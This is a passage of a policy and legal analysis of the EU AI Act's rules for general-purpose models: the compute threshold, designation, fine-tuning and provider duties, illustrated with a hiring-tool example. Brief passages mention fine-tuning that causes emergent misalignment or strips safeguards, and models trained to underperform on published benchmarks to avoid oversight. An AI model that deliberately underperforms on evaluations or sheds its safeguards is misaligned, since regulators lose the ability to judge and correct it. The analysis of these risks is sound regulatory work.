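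Supporters of a compute threshold mainly argued that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Researchers had found that a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as its training compute grows, a pattern known as "scaling laws". More capable models can do more harm if misused, and their failures matter more because people use them more widely and rely on them more. The link between compute and capability also makes the threshold hard to evade, since a developer that cuts compute to stay below it will usually end up with a weaker model.

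Heim and Koessler called training compute a crude proxy for a model's capability and an even cruder one for its risk. They proposed using a compute threshold to select models for scrutiny, then choosing safeguards based on the results of that scrutiny rather than on compute.

Heim also worked on the Joint Research Centre study a year later, which is more cautious about compute. In it, Erben and colleagues still consider compute the best proxy available before deployment, and they cite data on 231 language models in which larger training runs were associated with smaller errors. But they find that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. Compute only weakly predicts average results across many tasks, and it does not reliably predict results on any single task.

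The share of compute that goes into later training has changed quickly. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually took only about 1 per cent as much compute. Soon afterwards, the figure for DeepSeek's R1 was 20 per cent, which Erben and colleagues admit they would probably not have foreseen a year earlier. EU lawmakers had included fine-tuning from the start, which has proved a better choice than counting pre-training alone.

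Compute is still difficult to do without, but providers may find it easier to misreport. The AI Office can compare a provider's estimates by both methods and look for models that perform suspiciously well for their declared compute. But if a provider gives two false figures that agree, only access to the hardware or to a cloud company's records would expose them. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether the Act gives regulators a right to cloud records at all.

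### Capable models below the line

The most sustained criticism comes from Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank CERRE that Amazon and Microsoft, among others, supported. Their standard is technological neutrality, the principle that a law should address what a technology does and not how it works. They find that the Act's definition of an AI system meets this standard because it covers any technique, and that the definition of a general-purpose model largely meets it too. They find that the compute figures don't meet it, and they expect those figures to become unreliable as developers find other ways to improve models.

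In distillation, a large model acts as teacher to a smaller one, which can come close to the teacher's performance with a fraction of the compute. Under the guidelines, the teacher's training compute does not count towards the student's total. Suppose a 405-billion-parameter model, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, writes a trillion tokens of private training text for a smaller model. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this adds only about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to the student's total.

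Meyers and colleagues argue that a distilled model probably inherits risks from its parent, so it may be dangerous even if its training compute is below the threshold. The Commission has closed part of this gap by treating everything that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. Meyers and colleagues read this as including the provider's own distilled versions. But it does not cover a model that one company distils from the outputs of another company's model.

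Fine-tuning causes a similar problem, even though its compute counts towards the total. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues describe, a model with 1.3 billion parameters went from 45 to 68 per cent on a test of school mathematics after extra training that used about 2 per cent of the original compute. Adding 2 per cent to the total barely changes where a model stands relative to the 10^25 threshold. The example concerns one narrow skill, though, and small models still seem to lack the flexible reasoning of large ones.

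Compute used when a model runs does not count toward the threshold. Some models, such as OpenAI's o1, work through a problem at length before answering and do better on hard questions as a result. Recital 111 includes only computation before deployment, so a provider can let its model work longer on each problem without changing the total. The duty to assess risks partly makes up for this, since signatories of the Code have to consider the computing power available when the model runs. But that duty applies only to models already classified as having systemic risk.

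A more complicated objection is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips, for example, while Meta used 16,384 for Llama 3.1 405B. An ability that once took 10^25 FLOP will therefore appear in models well below the threshold. If the threshold is meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, it will miss more of them each year.

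But the Act's stated purpose is to identify models with high-impact capabilities, which it defines relative to the best models of the day. The compute threshold is therefore mistaken only if it excludes a model that matches the best of its own time, not one that matches the best of 2023. According to Erben and colleagues, companies have tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models, which has kept the most capable models among those trained with the most compute. The objection is therefore weaker than it first appears, but only because the Act measures danger relative to the best current models, which has problems of its own.

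Finally, the compute threshold also misses small specialised models. Hacker and colleagues worry that small systems embedded deep in critical infrastructure could do great damage with very little compute. The use-based rules help here because Annex III lists critical infrastructure. They help less with a specialised model that has no listed use, such as the protein model ESM3, which may not count as a general-purpose model either.

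Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as an alternative. It is easier to measure than compute, harder to manipulate and does not depend on any particular technique, and it reflects the idea that risk grows with the number of people exposed. The Digital Services Act already uses this measure. But nobody knows before a model's release how many users it will have, as Heim and Koessler had pointed out, and a model that helps someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even with a single user. The number of users would suit systemic risks that come from a model's reach, such as large-scale discrimination, and could supplement compute but not replace it.

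### Was 10^25 a political figure?

Ebers, who objects to the model rules in general, also argues that the specific compute threshold is arbitrary. According to Ebers, France and Germany successfully lobbied during the negotiations for a threshold that would keep the models of their own start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below it.

The motive is plausible, since both governments had opposed binding rules on models only weeks before the deal of December 2023. But there is also a technical explanation. Erben and colleagues think the figure was probably meant to capture models as capable as the most advanced ones at the time of drafting. A rough calculation supports this. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, on about 25,000 A100 chips. Large training runs usually last two to four months and achieve 20 to 60 per cent of the chips' top speed. GPT-4 would then have taken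 between about 8 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a threshold meant to catch it and little else would fall close to 10^25.

Later events also count against the strong form of the lobbying story. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* lists Mistral's Large 2 among the models above the threshold, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o and xAI's Grok 4. If the threshold was meant to protect Mistral, it did so only briefly. Negotiators who wanted longer protection could have copied the 10^26 threshold in the American order, which was then a few weeks old.

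Lobbying may still explain why the threshold was not lower. Any threshold just under GPT-4 would have excluded the European companies at the time, so the same number could suit both a government protecting its start-ups and an engineer trying to identify the most advanced models. Ebers's complaint about the lack of published evidence is stronger, since even a study for the Commission's own research centre has to infer why lawmakers chose 10^25.

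### Ordinary models above the line

Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If that pace has continued, the largest training runs of late 2026 are roughly 60 to 125 times as large as those of late 2023, when negotiators agreed on the threshold. A threshold that once separated the best model from the rest would now include many models that are not among the most advanced.

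Nobody outside the companies can say exactly how many models exceed 10^25 FLOP, because developers seldom report their training compute. In 2025, Erben and colleagues used data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, to forecast the number at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. The range is too wide to show much except that the number could be large. The count for the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP is firmer. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general-purpose AI model or not*, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above it when the guidelines came out, and another 126 that might be.

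Erben and colleagues want the upper threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, few enough for a regulator to examine thoroughly. They conclude that 10^25 covers too many, including older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and they recommend 10^26. Hacker and colleagues add that 10^25 also covers models that took a lot of compute to train but are little used in society. Whether including those models is a mistake depends on the risk in question. A model with few users can cause little discrimination at scale, but one that can help build weapons could still be stolen.

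### What a presumption can repair

The Act only presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, so these errors need not be final. The presumption puts the burden of proof on the provider, which can try to show, for instance with benchmark results, that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission accepts this as a ground for leaving the systemic-risk class. Meeting the heavier duties in the meantime adds a modest cost for a company that could afford the training run. The duties also adapt to some extent, since a developer whose evaluations find little danger has little to mitigate. This is close to Heim and Koessler's idea of using compute as a first filter.

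A model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations is not presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but Article 51(1) still classes it as a model with systemic risk if it has them. The European Commission confirms that a provider must comply from the moment its model meets this condition. Yet the Commission recognises only two triggers for the duty to notify, the 10^25 threshold and a related one for modified models. A company that distils a model as good as the best on the market could therefore have all the duties of Article 55 but no duty to notify the Commission. It might not even know that it has those duties, since in July 2025 the Commission had yet to specify the benchmarks and other tools for recognising high-impact capabilities. The remedy is for the Commission to designate the model itself, which it can do only if it knows about the model.

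So the presumption addresses the objection that compute catches harmless models, but not the objection that it misses dangerous ones. This is odd, because lawmakers seem to have been more afraid of missing dangerous models. Meyers and colleagues infer this from the Act's procedures, which make it easier to add a model to the class than to remove one. Distillation, longer reasoning, and fine-tuning that takes little compute all make misses more likely.

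Meyers and colleagues expect the compute threshold to matter less over time. They compare it with the turnover thresholds in EU merger control, which remain useful because the Commission has to sort through many deals from across the economy. Only a few companies train models near the frontier, so the AI Office can get to know each one and judge its models on richer evidence. That seems right for models that already exist. But when a model is still being planned, a compute estimate is the only evidence available, so it remains the AI Office's earliest warning.

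## What can the Commission do when the compute test is wrong?

The compute test can put a mediocre model in the systemic-risk class or leave out a model that matches the best on the market. Under Article 52, a provider can argue that its model does not belong in the class, and the Commission can add models that the test misses. If the test fails for many models, the Commission can change it by delegated act, a measure that amends or supplements non-essential parts of a law without the full legislative procedure.

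### When a provider thinks its model does not belong

The provider must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities or it learns that the model will. The notification must include supporting information, usually a compute estimate. The AI Office has an email address and guidance for these notifications, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

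With the notification, the provider may argue against classification, either because the model falls well short of the most advanced ones or because, although it matches them, its specific characteristics make it safe. The first argument looks much easier to win, because the provider can compare models on benchmarks. For the second, the provider would have to show that none of the harms in the definition of systemic risk applies, including harm to society as a whole.

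The timing makes both arguments harder. Suppose a developer plans a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP on an untried design and expects a mediocre result. If it has to notify before training starts, it has no benchmark results and can offer only a forecast. Article 52 has no separate step for evidence that emerges after training, but it doesn't prohibit a provider from sending some.

If the provider's arguments are not sufficiently substantiated and it has not shown that the model presents no systemic risks, the Commission rejects them and the model keeps its systemic-risk classification. Article 52 sets no deadline for this decision. The heavier duties apply in the meantime, so a delay burdens the provider rather than the public.

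### When the Commission thinks a model is missing

If the compute test misses a model, the Commission can still designate it, which means deciding that the model presents systemic risks. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of experts who advise the AI Office. It can also designate a model presenting systemic risks if it learns of the model without having been notified. In these cases the Commission cannot rely on a numerical threshold and has to justify its decision under the criteria in Annex XIII.

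The panel has 60 members, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, and the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate is Lead Scientific Adviser. Members must be independent of all AI providers and publish their interests. They can alert the AI Office if they suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. An alert must give facts and reasons, and the panel can ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider. Alerts could help with the models the Commission is least likely to hear about, such as a distilled model whose provider has no duty to notify, because outside experts may spot such a model from its test results.

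An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to act. Article 52(4) mentions only alerts about a concrete risk, although an alert that a model meets the conditions for the class seems a more natural reason to designate it. This is probably a drafting error, and it matters little because the Commission can act on its own initiative after reading any alert.

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, and again six months after each refusal. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. Such reasons will often arise with time, since a model near the frontier in 2026 may be far behind it a year later. But Article 52 gives this right only to providers of designated models. A provider that failed to rebut the compute presumption has no such right, though its model falls behind just as quickly. It is hard to see a reason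 for the difference.

Finally, Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets, but sets no deadline. By early December 2026, sixteen months after the model rules began to apply, the Commission appears to have published no list and announced no designation. Companies that build on these models therefore have to rely on unofficial lists.

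Outsiders may not learn of the other steps. Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish a provider's arguments or its own answer, and Article 90 does not require the panel to publish its alerts. According to the Arab48 news report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Commission draws on the panel's recommendations. Outsiders cannot learn of these steps from the Commission's first formal requests for information, made in late August 2026, either. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some of the requests concerned safety and security, but that the Commission has not named the recipients.

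### The seven criteria

When it designates a model, the Commission has to take seven criteria into account:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the data set, measured for example in tokens;
- training compute, in FLOP or estimated from the cost, duration or energy use of training;
- the types of input and output, such as text to image, the state of the art for each type, and special kinds of data such as biological sequences;
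- benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to;
- whether the model has a high impact on the internal market because of its reach;
- the number of registered end-users.

The first three criteria largely repeat the compute test, so a small distilled model will score low on all of them. If the Commission weighted every criterion equally, three would count against designating a model that the compute test had missed. The exception is data quality, because a small model trained on text written by a much stronger one may be more capable than its size suggests.

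The criterion on types of input and output prevents unfair comparisons, for instance between a video model and a language model. It mentions biological sequences, which suggests that lawmakers had in mind models that work with proteins or DNA. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so it cannot use this criterion for a specialised protein model outside that definition.

Benchmarks and evaluations are the most direct evidence of capability. In its answers to questions about AI agents, the European Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for a designation. The tools a model can use depend partly on the product around it, so a decision about the model may depend on how other companies connect it to software.

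The last two criteria concern reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the internal market once a provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. This presumption settles only one of the seven criteria, so the Commission still has to decide whether the model belongs in the class. A company that sells access through accounts can easily count its registered users, but a model whose weights anyone can download may run in thousands of products without having any. The annex sets no number for end-users, though Carey gives a figure of one million.

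Article 51(1)(b) seems to allow the Commission to designate a model for its reach alone, since it refers to "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models. For example, a mid-range model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that has 40,000 business customers in the Union easily meets the presumption of reach. Its provider could reply that a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which a popular but ordinary model lacks. That would be a serious argument in court, and a designation that also relied on evaluations would be much easier to defend.

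Carey finds it unclear whether the Commission has to use every criterion and how it should weigh them. The Commission does have to consider them all, because under the text it "shall take into account" the whole list, but the text gives no weights. The Commission's research centre has begun work on measures other than compute. Its collection of six external studies, presented in October 2025 (European Commission, 2025), includes one on reach as a criterion for systemic risk and another on identifying high-impact capabilities.

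### Changing the test itself

Designation and rebuttal deal with one model at a time, which is slow if the threshold is out of date. Article 51(3) therefore requires the Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can also supplement the benchmarks and indicators. Article 52(4) lets it specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII.

Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts a delegated act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time. The act enters into force unless one of them objects within three months, a period that either can extend by another three. They can block the act but not amend it. The Commission's power to adopt these acts runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke it at any time.

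The Commission could use this procedure to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, as Erben and colleagues recommend. This would relieve many providers, but it would not show how dangerous their models are. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer be presumed to belong to the class, but it would still belong if it matched the best models. Its provider would no longer have to notify the Commission on the basis of compute, so the AI Office would have to find such models itself.

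The Commission's power is also limited by Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which, as Carey explains, allows delegated acts to change only the non-essential elements of a law. The number 10^25 is presumably non-essential, since lawmakers expressly let the Commission change it. Adding a benchmark also seems to be allowed, because Article 51(3) mentions benchmarks. The Commission would probably go too far if it presumed high-impact capabilities from the number of users instead of compute, because that would replace the lawmakers' test with a different idea of which models matter. It also has no delegated power to rewrite the definition of systemic risk or add duties to Article 55, so either change would need a new law.

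Carey expected the Commission to use delegated acts often because training compute grows so quickly. But the threshold was still 10^25 two years after the Act entered into force, according to the text that Osborne Clarke updated on 30 July 2026. Lawmakers did not change it in the Omnibus, and the Commission describes it as "currently under review".

### How the Commission corrects the rules on uses

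The Commission has a similar power to correct the general test in the use-based rules. Under Article 7, it can add or change high-risk uses in Annex III by delegated act. A new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas, such as employment or education, and must pose a risk at least equivalent to that of uses already on the list. The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses significant risks, if this does not reduce overall protection. Adding a new area would take new legislation. The Commission must review the list every year, but the Omnibus postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 7, so the Commission probably cannot amend the list before December 2027.

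The criteria in Article 7 are also unweighted, but they focus more on people. The Commission has to consider whether a type of system has already caused harm, how dependent or vulnerable the people affected are, whether they can reverse the outcome, and what benefits the system brings. The criteria in Annex XIII cover how large, capable and widely used a model is, but none of them concerns harm. Harm becomes relevant when the scientific panel alerts the AI Office to a concrete risk, but the Commission does not have to wait for an alert.

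The two sets of rules differ more on individual products, because the Commission cannot designate a single hiring tool as high-risk. If a provider claims that its tool is on the Annex III list but poses no significant risk, a national market surveillance authority can evaluate the tool under Article 80. If the authority disagrees, it orders the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and it can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid them. In the text that Osborne Clarke marked up, Article 75a gives the AI Office the same powers over certain systems, mainly those built on the provider's own model. But neither the AI Office nor a national authority can use Article 80 to make a system high-risk if its use is not on the list.

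Most of this asymmetry seems justified. The danger of a hiring tool comes mainly from its use, so one rule can cover all hiring tools and treat competitors alike. There are also far too many tools for the Commission to examine each one. General-purpose models are few, and two models that do the same tasks can differ greatly in what they would enable a criminal to do, so individual decisions make more sense than a list of model types. The asymmetry is harder to justify for a system that is unusually dangerous in an unlisted use, where an individual decision would help just as much.

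### Flexibility and legal certainty

Deciding model by model makes the law harder to predict. Carey argues that the model rules offer companies only procedural predictability, because the law's standards are expected to change. A company can learn who will decide about its model and by what steps, but not what the decision will be.

The compute presumption provides more certainty than this criticism suggests. The Commission is very unlikely to designate an ordinary model whose planned training compute is low. The uncertainty mainly affects companies with strong models below the threshold. They can run the same benchmarks as the Commission, so they should have some idea of whether their models might be designated.

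An unexpected designation could be expensive for these providers, though. Article 52 provides no transition period after a designation. A company that has released its model under an open-source licence would lose its exemptions from documentation duties and, if it is based outside the Union, would have to appoint a representative. It would also have to protect a model that anyone may already have downloaded. It might have released the model differently if it had known that designation was likely.

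The Commission could reduce this problem by using a delegated act to set a threshold for the number of end-users in Annex XIII, or by publishing the benchmark results at which it would normally consider designation. Developers might then keep a model's scores just below the published level, or train it to do badly on the tests. But the Commission could still designate a model that stayed below these figures, provided it had not made them a safe harbour.

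## What happens when a general-purpose model is changed or built into a product?

The two sets of rules meet when a company turns a general-purpose model into a product. Suppose the software firm with the CV-sorting tool takes a systemic-risk model, trains it further on records of past hiring, and sells the result to the supermarket chain as a tool that ranks job applicants. A few provisions determine what information the model's developer must pass on and when a company that changes a model or a product becomes responsible for it.

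### What the developer has to hand over

The developer places the model on the market by making it available to the firm in the Union, and so takes on all the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The duty that helps the firm most is to document the model for companies that build on it (Article 53(1)(b)).

Annex XII sets the minimum content of this documentation:

- the tasks the model is meant for, and the kinds of system it can go into;
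- the licence, the acceptable-use policy, the release date and the means of distribution;
- the architecture and the number of parameters;
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the tools, software and infrastructure needed to integrate the model;
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer curated it.

Most of the information on the list helps an engineer connect the model to other software. The list does not include test results, such as how often the model favours men over equally qualified women, which the firm would need to judge its ranking tool. The firm can argue that it needs such results to comply with the high-risk rules and that the list is only a minimum. The developer can reply that Article 53 protects its trade secrets. Neither the Act nor the model guidelines settle how much weight each argument should get.

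A developer can avoid these duties by clearly excluding its model from the Union market. If another firm obtains the model abroad and sells a product containing it in the Union anyway, the European Commission regards that firm as the model's provider. A small software company could then have to assess and reduce the systemic risks of a model it did not train.

### Does fine-tuning make the firm a model provider?

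Under Recital 97, fine-tuning can turn one model into a new one, but the Act does not specify when the company that fine-tuned it becomes the new model's provider. Sun and colleagues attribute this uncertainty partly to the Act's lack of a definition of "AI model", and note that it may leave some modified models unregulated. In its model guidelines, the European Commission considers a modifier a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than one third as much compute as training the original model.

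Suppose the firm starts from a model with 405 billion parameters, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. One third of that is about 1.3 × 10^25. The firm fine-tunes the model on 100,000 past applications of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, which makes 300 million tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 7.3 × 10^20 FLOP

Four A100 chips could do this in about a week at full speed. The computation used is about 1/17,000 of the threshold, so the firm does not become a model provider, and the developer remains responsible for the model.

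If a firm does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, it uses one third of a fixed threshold instead. That threshold is 10^25 FLOP for systemic-risk models (set by the Act) and 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models (set by the Commission). The table applies both versions of the test to this model and to a smaller one with 70 billion parameters.

| | 405 billion parameters, systemic risk | 70 billion parameters, no systemic risk |
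|---|---|---|
| Original training compute | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Threshold if the firm knows this figure | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Training text needed to reach it | 5.2 trillion tokens | 5 trillion tokens |
| Threshold if the firm cannot know or estimate it | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Training text needed to reach it | 1.4 trillion tokens | 79 billion tokens |

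The fallback puts the firm at a disadvantage when the developer does not disclose the original model's training compute. For the smaller model, not knowing that figure makes the threshold about 63 times lower. Annex XII requires developers to tell their customers the number of parameters, but not the training compute or the amount of training data. The firm would need both the number of parameters and the amount of data to estimate the compute. The simplest fix would be to add training compute to Annex XII.

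The problem is smaller in practice than in the table, because developers that keep their compute secret often keep their weights secret too. Customers then fine-tune the model through the developer's online service. The Commission decides case by case who the modifier is in such an arrangement, and regards control over the weights as an important factor, so the customer might not count as the modifier.

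If the firm did cross the threshold, its documentation, copyright policy and summary of training content would need to cover only its own modification. A firm from outside the Union would also need a representative within it. The duties would be much heavier if the original were a systemic-risk model. The Commission presumes that a modified version of such a model also has high-impact capabilities, so the firm would have to notify the Commission and comply with Article 55. The Commission's reason is that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification changes the systemic risk.

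The one-third rule therefore exempts nearly everyone who modifies a model, and the Commission expects few modifiers to meet the threshold at present. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that many European businesses modify existing models, and that those making small changes should not be unduly burdened. The rule may apply to more companies later, as fine-tuning becomes more intensive.

### Checking what the change does

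Legal scholar Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management at Oxford, argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that compute is a poor measure of how much a modification matters. They explain that even a little fine-tuning can make a model misbehave in unexpected ways, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Someone can also remove a model's safeguards with little compute. And some changes involve no training, such as connecting a model to a collection of documents from which it draws its answers.

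Hacker and Holweg consider making every fine-tuner prove that the model's risks have not changed, but regard this as too burdensome for companies without the staff to test models. They instead propose a hybrid test. A company that exceeds the one-third compute threshold would normally be a provider, as under the Commission's rule. A company below it would have to carry out "consequence scanning", a short structured review of what could go wrong because of the change. This method comes from an engineering technique for listing the ways a product can fail and rating each by severity, frequency and ease of detection. If the review found major new or increased risks, the company would be a provider despite using little compute.

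For example, connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would not make the company a provider, but connecting it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency could. Fine-tuning on clean industrial data would be harmless, while fine-tuning on hate speech would not. Hacker and Holweg also argue that an increase in any relevant risk would bring the basic duties in Articles 53 and 54, but only an increase in systemic risk would bring those in Article 55.

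The software firm could easily fail this test. If its records come from employers that preferred men, fine-tuning on them may teach the model the same preference, and the review ought to reveal this. But becoming a model provider would add little protection for applicants, because the firm already has to manage risks and check its training data as the provider of a high-risk system. The basic model duties mostly concern documentation and copyright, and none obliges a provider to reduce bias. They would not require this for car insurance either, which is not a listed high-risk use, although Hacker and Holweg mention it as a case their test should cover.

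The hybrid test is more useful for systemic risks outside the listed uses. Hacker and Holweg imagine a company that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model into a chatbot that spreads hate. A chatbot is not high-risk as such, the original model's developer had no part in the change, and the fine-tuning uses far too little compute to make the company a provider. Under the one-third rule alone, nobody would have to assess the modified model, but the hybrid test would require the company to do so.

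One objection to the test is that Article 25, the provision on changes of responsibility, covers high-risk systems, not models, so Hacker and Holweg have to apply it by analogy. Another is that the modifier would judge its own change, and "major risk" is harder to check than a number. However, the Commission's position is closer to theirs than the one-third rule suggests. It depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model, and the compute figure is only an indicator. The Commission could therefore treat the creator of the hate chatbot as a provider under its existing guidelines if the change in systemic risk was large enough. But a company that had relied on the figure could reasonably feel misled.

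The Commission's final test for modifiers also omits a useful rule from its consultation draft. Under that rule, a modifier would have become the provider of a systemic-risk model if its own training took the combined total past 10^25 FLOP for the first time. Hacker and Holweg welcomed this as a way to stop companies from splitting up the development of a large model. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total exceeds 10^25, but the second company has used less than one third of the original compute and would not normally count as a provider under the final test.

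### The tool that ranks applicants

The use-based rules classify the firm's tool by its intended purpose, as the provider describes it, regardless of the amount of fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May, apply this to hiring. A tool that scores applicants or lists the "top 5 candidates" is high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because human review does not change the tool's purpose. A tool that only converts CVs from one file format to another may be exempt, since that is just preparation for an assessment. The Commission also judges a combination of AI components as a whole, so the firm cannot avoid the high-risk class by splitting its tool into parts that seem harmless on their own.

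As the provider of this tool, the firm will have to meet all the high-risk requirements from 2 December 2027. These include stating in the instructions what level of accuracy customers can expect. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) points out that the Act does not prescribe how to measure this level. It argues that if a firm keeps retraining its model, the stated accuracy should describe the whole training procedure, because one version's test results do not describe the next version.

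To do all this, the firm needs more help than Annex XII guarantees. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies it with a system, tool, service, component or process must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the supplier will provide. This includes suppliers of narrow models, so the right to information that Kutterer found missing in their case partly exists, but the two companies have to work out its content themselves.

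Open-source suppliers are exempt from the written agreements required by Article 25(4), unless they supply a general-purpose model. This exception fits badly with the model rules. Under Article 53(1)(b), the developer of an open-source general-purpose model without systemic risk does not have to write documentation for downstream firms. But if one of those firms builds the model into a hiring tool, the developer must make a written agreement with it. Anyone can download such a model, so the developer may never have heard of the firm.

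The same difficulty arises when a firm rents a model through a cloud company. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, observes that the firm then has a contract with the cloud company but often none with the developer. Read literally, Article 25(4) requires an agreement between two companies that have no dealings with each other. If the firm uses AI agents that call on several models and outside web services, it may not be able to identify all its suppliers.

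Schnurr proposes passing information along the existing contracts, from the developer to the cloud company and then to the firm. Suppliers would have duties under Article 25(4) only if they had a direct contract with the firm concerning the high-risk system. They could rule out high-risk use in their terms, unless they marketed their product for it or knowingly accepted it. Schnurr fears that otherwise suppliers would refuse to serve high-risk sectors, or the high-risk rules would spread to ordinary digital services.

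These proposals would suit suppliers, and Apple and Microsoft were among the companies that supported the paper. They are workable, though, because nobody can sign an agreement with an unknown party. Their weakness is that Article 25(4) does not clearly oblige a developer to answer the cloud company. Schnurr acknowledges this and calls for guidance. The gap is smaller for general-purpose models because the duty in Article 53(1)(b) does not depend on a contract.

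How much information the firm may ask for is also uncertain. Schnurr suggests that each request should serve a specific duty under the Act, and that suppliers should have to disclose more when their component has more influence on the system's risks. A ranking tool depends heavily on its model, so the firm could ask how the developer tested the model and request warning of updates that might change the rankings. Schnurr would let the developer give very sensitive information to a regulator or trusted third party instead of the firm, although Article 25(4) does not currently provide for this. The AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms. Meyers and colleagues point out that after the sale, there is no general duty to share information about serious incidents if the model does not pose systemic risk.

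### How an employer can become a provider

If the supermarket chain uses the tool as sold, it is only a deployer. It must follow the instructions, monitor how the tool works and report serious incidents to the firm and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to assess them. It does not have to assess the effect on fundamental rights, because Article 27 imposes that duty mainly on public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance.

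Under Article 25(1), the chain would take over the provider's duties in any of three situations:

- it puts its own name or trademark on the high-risk tool;
- it substantially modifies the tool, and the tool remains high-risk;
- it gives a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose system, a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

A modification is substantial only if the original provider did not foresee or plan it in the conformity assessment and it affects the tool's compliance or changes its purpose. The firm can therefore plan regular retraining in advance and describe it in the technical documentation. If the chain retrains the tool on its own staff records without such a plan, it may become the provider even though the training takes almost no compute. The same retraining can be a substantial modification of the tool but an insignificant one of the model inside it. The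 two tests are compatible because they allocate different duties, but companies will need to apply both.

The third situation is the easiest to get into by accident. Suppose the chain never buys the ranking tool, and its HR department runs a few job applications through ChatGPT instead. According to Hacker and Holweg, the chain immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if staff check every result by hand. It would then need risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment, even if the employee saw this as a quick experiment. Hacker and Holweg think companies can easily avoid this if their staff know which uses are high-risk.

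In the third situation, the original provider has to cooperate with the new one and supply information, technical access and other assistance. Under Article 25(2), this duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. The chain could then have all the duties of a provider without a right to the help it would need to fulfil them.

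### General-purpose systems in the draft guidelines

The European Commission's draft high-risk guidelines could shift much of this burden back to companies such as OpenAI. Under paragraph 12, if a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use, the intended purpose also includes high-risk uses, and the system is high-risk from the start. This applies in particular where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do. Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that many providers of general-purpose AI explicitly advertise it for human resources and recruitment.

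If ChatGPT is already high-risk because of how OpenAI presents it, the chain's HR department does not give it a new purpose by screening applicants with it. The chain then remains a deployer rather than becoming a provider, and OpenAI would have to meet the high-risk requirements. That seems fairer, since OpenAI can test the system and profits from advertising it for such work. But a system presented as suitable for everything could count as high-risk in many of the eight listed areas, and it is hard to see how a provider could demonstrate adequate accuracy for hiring, border control and exam marking together. Providers would probably exclude these uses clearly in all their materials, and an employer that ignored the exclusion would again become the provider.

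The draft also brings capabilities into the use-based rules. The Commission distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its foreseeable misuse, which lies outside that purpose. Yet in paragraph 12 it relies on what users could foreseeably do with a capable system. These positions are compatible as long as classification starts from the provider's own broad description of the system and foreseeable use only confirms it. If foreseeable use were enough on its own, almost every general-purpose system would be high-risk, and there would be little difference left between regulating uses and regulating capabilities.

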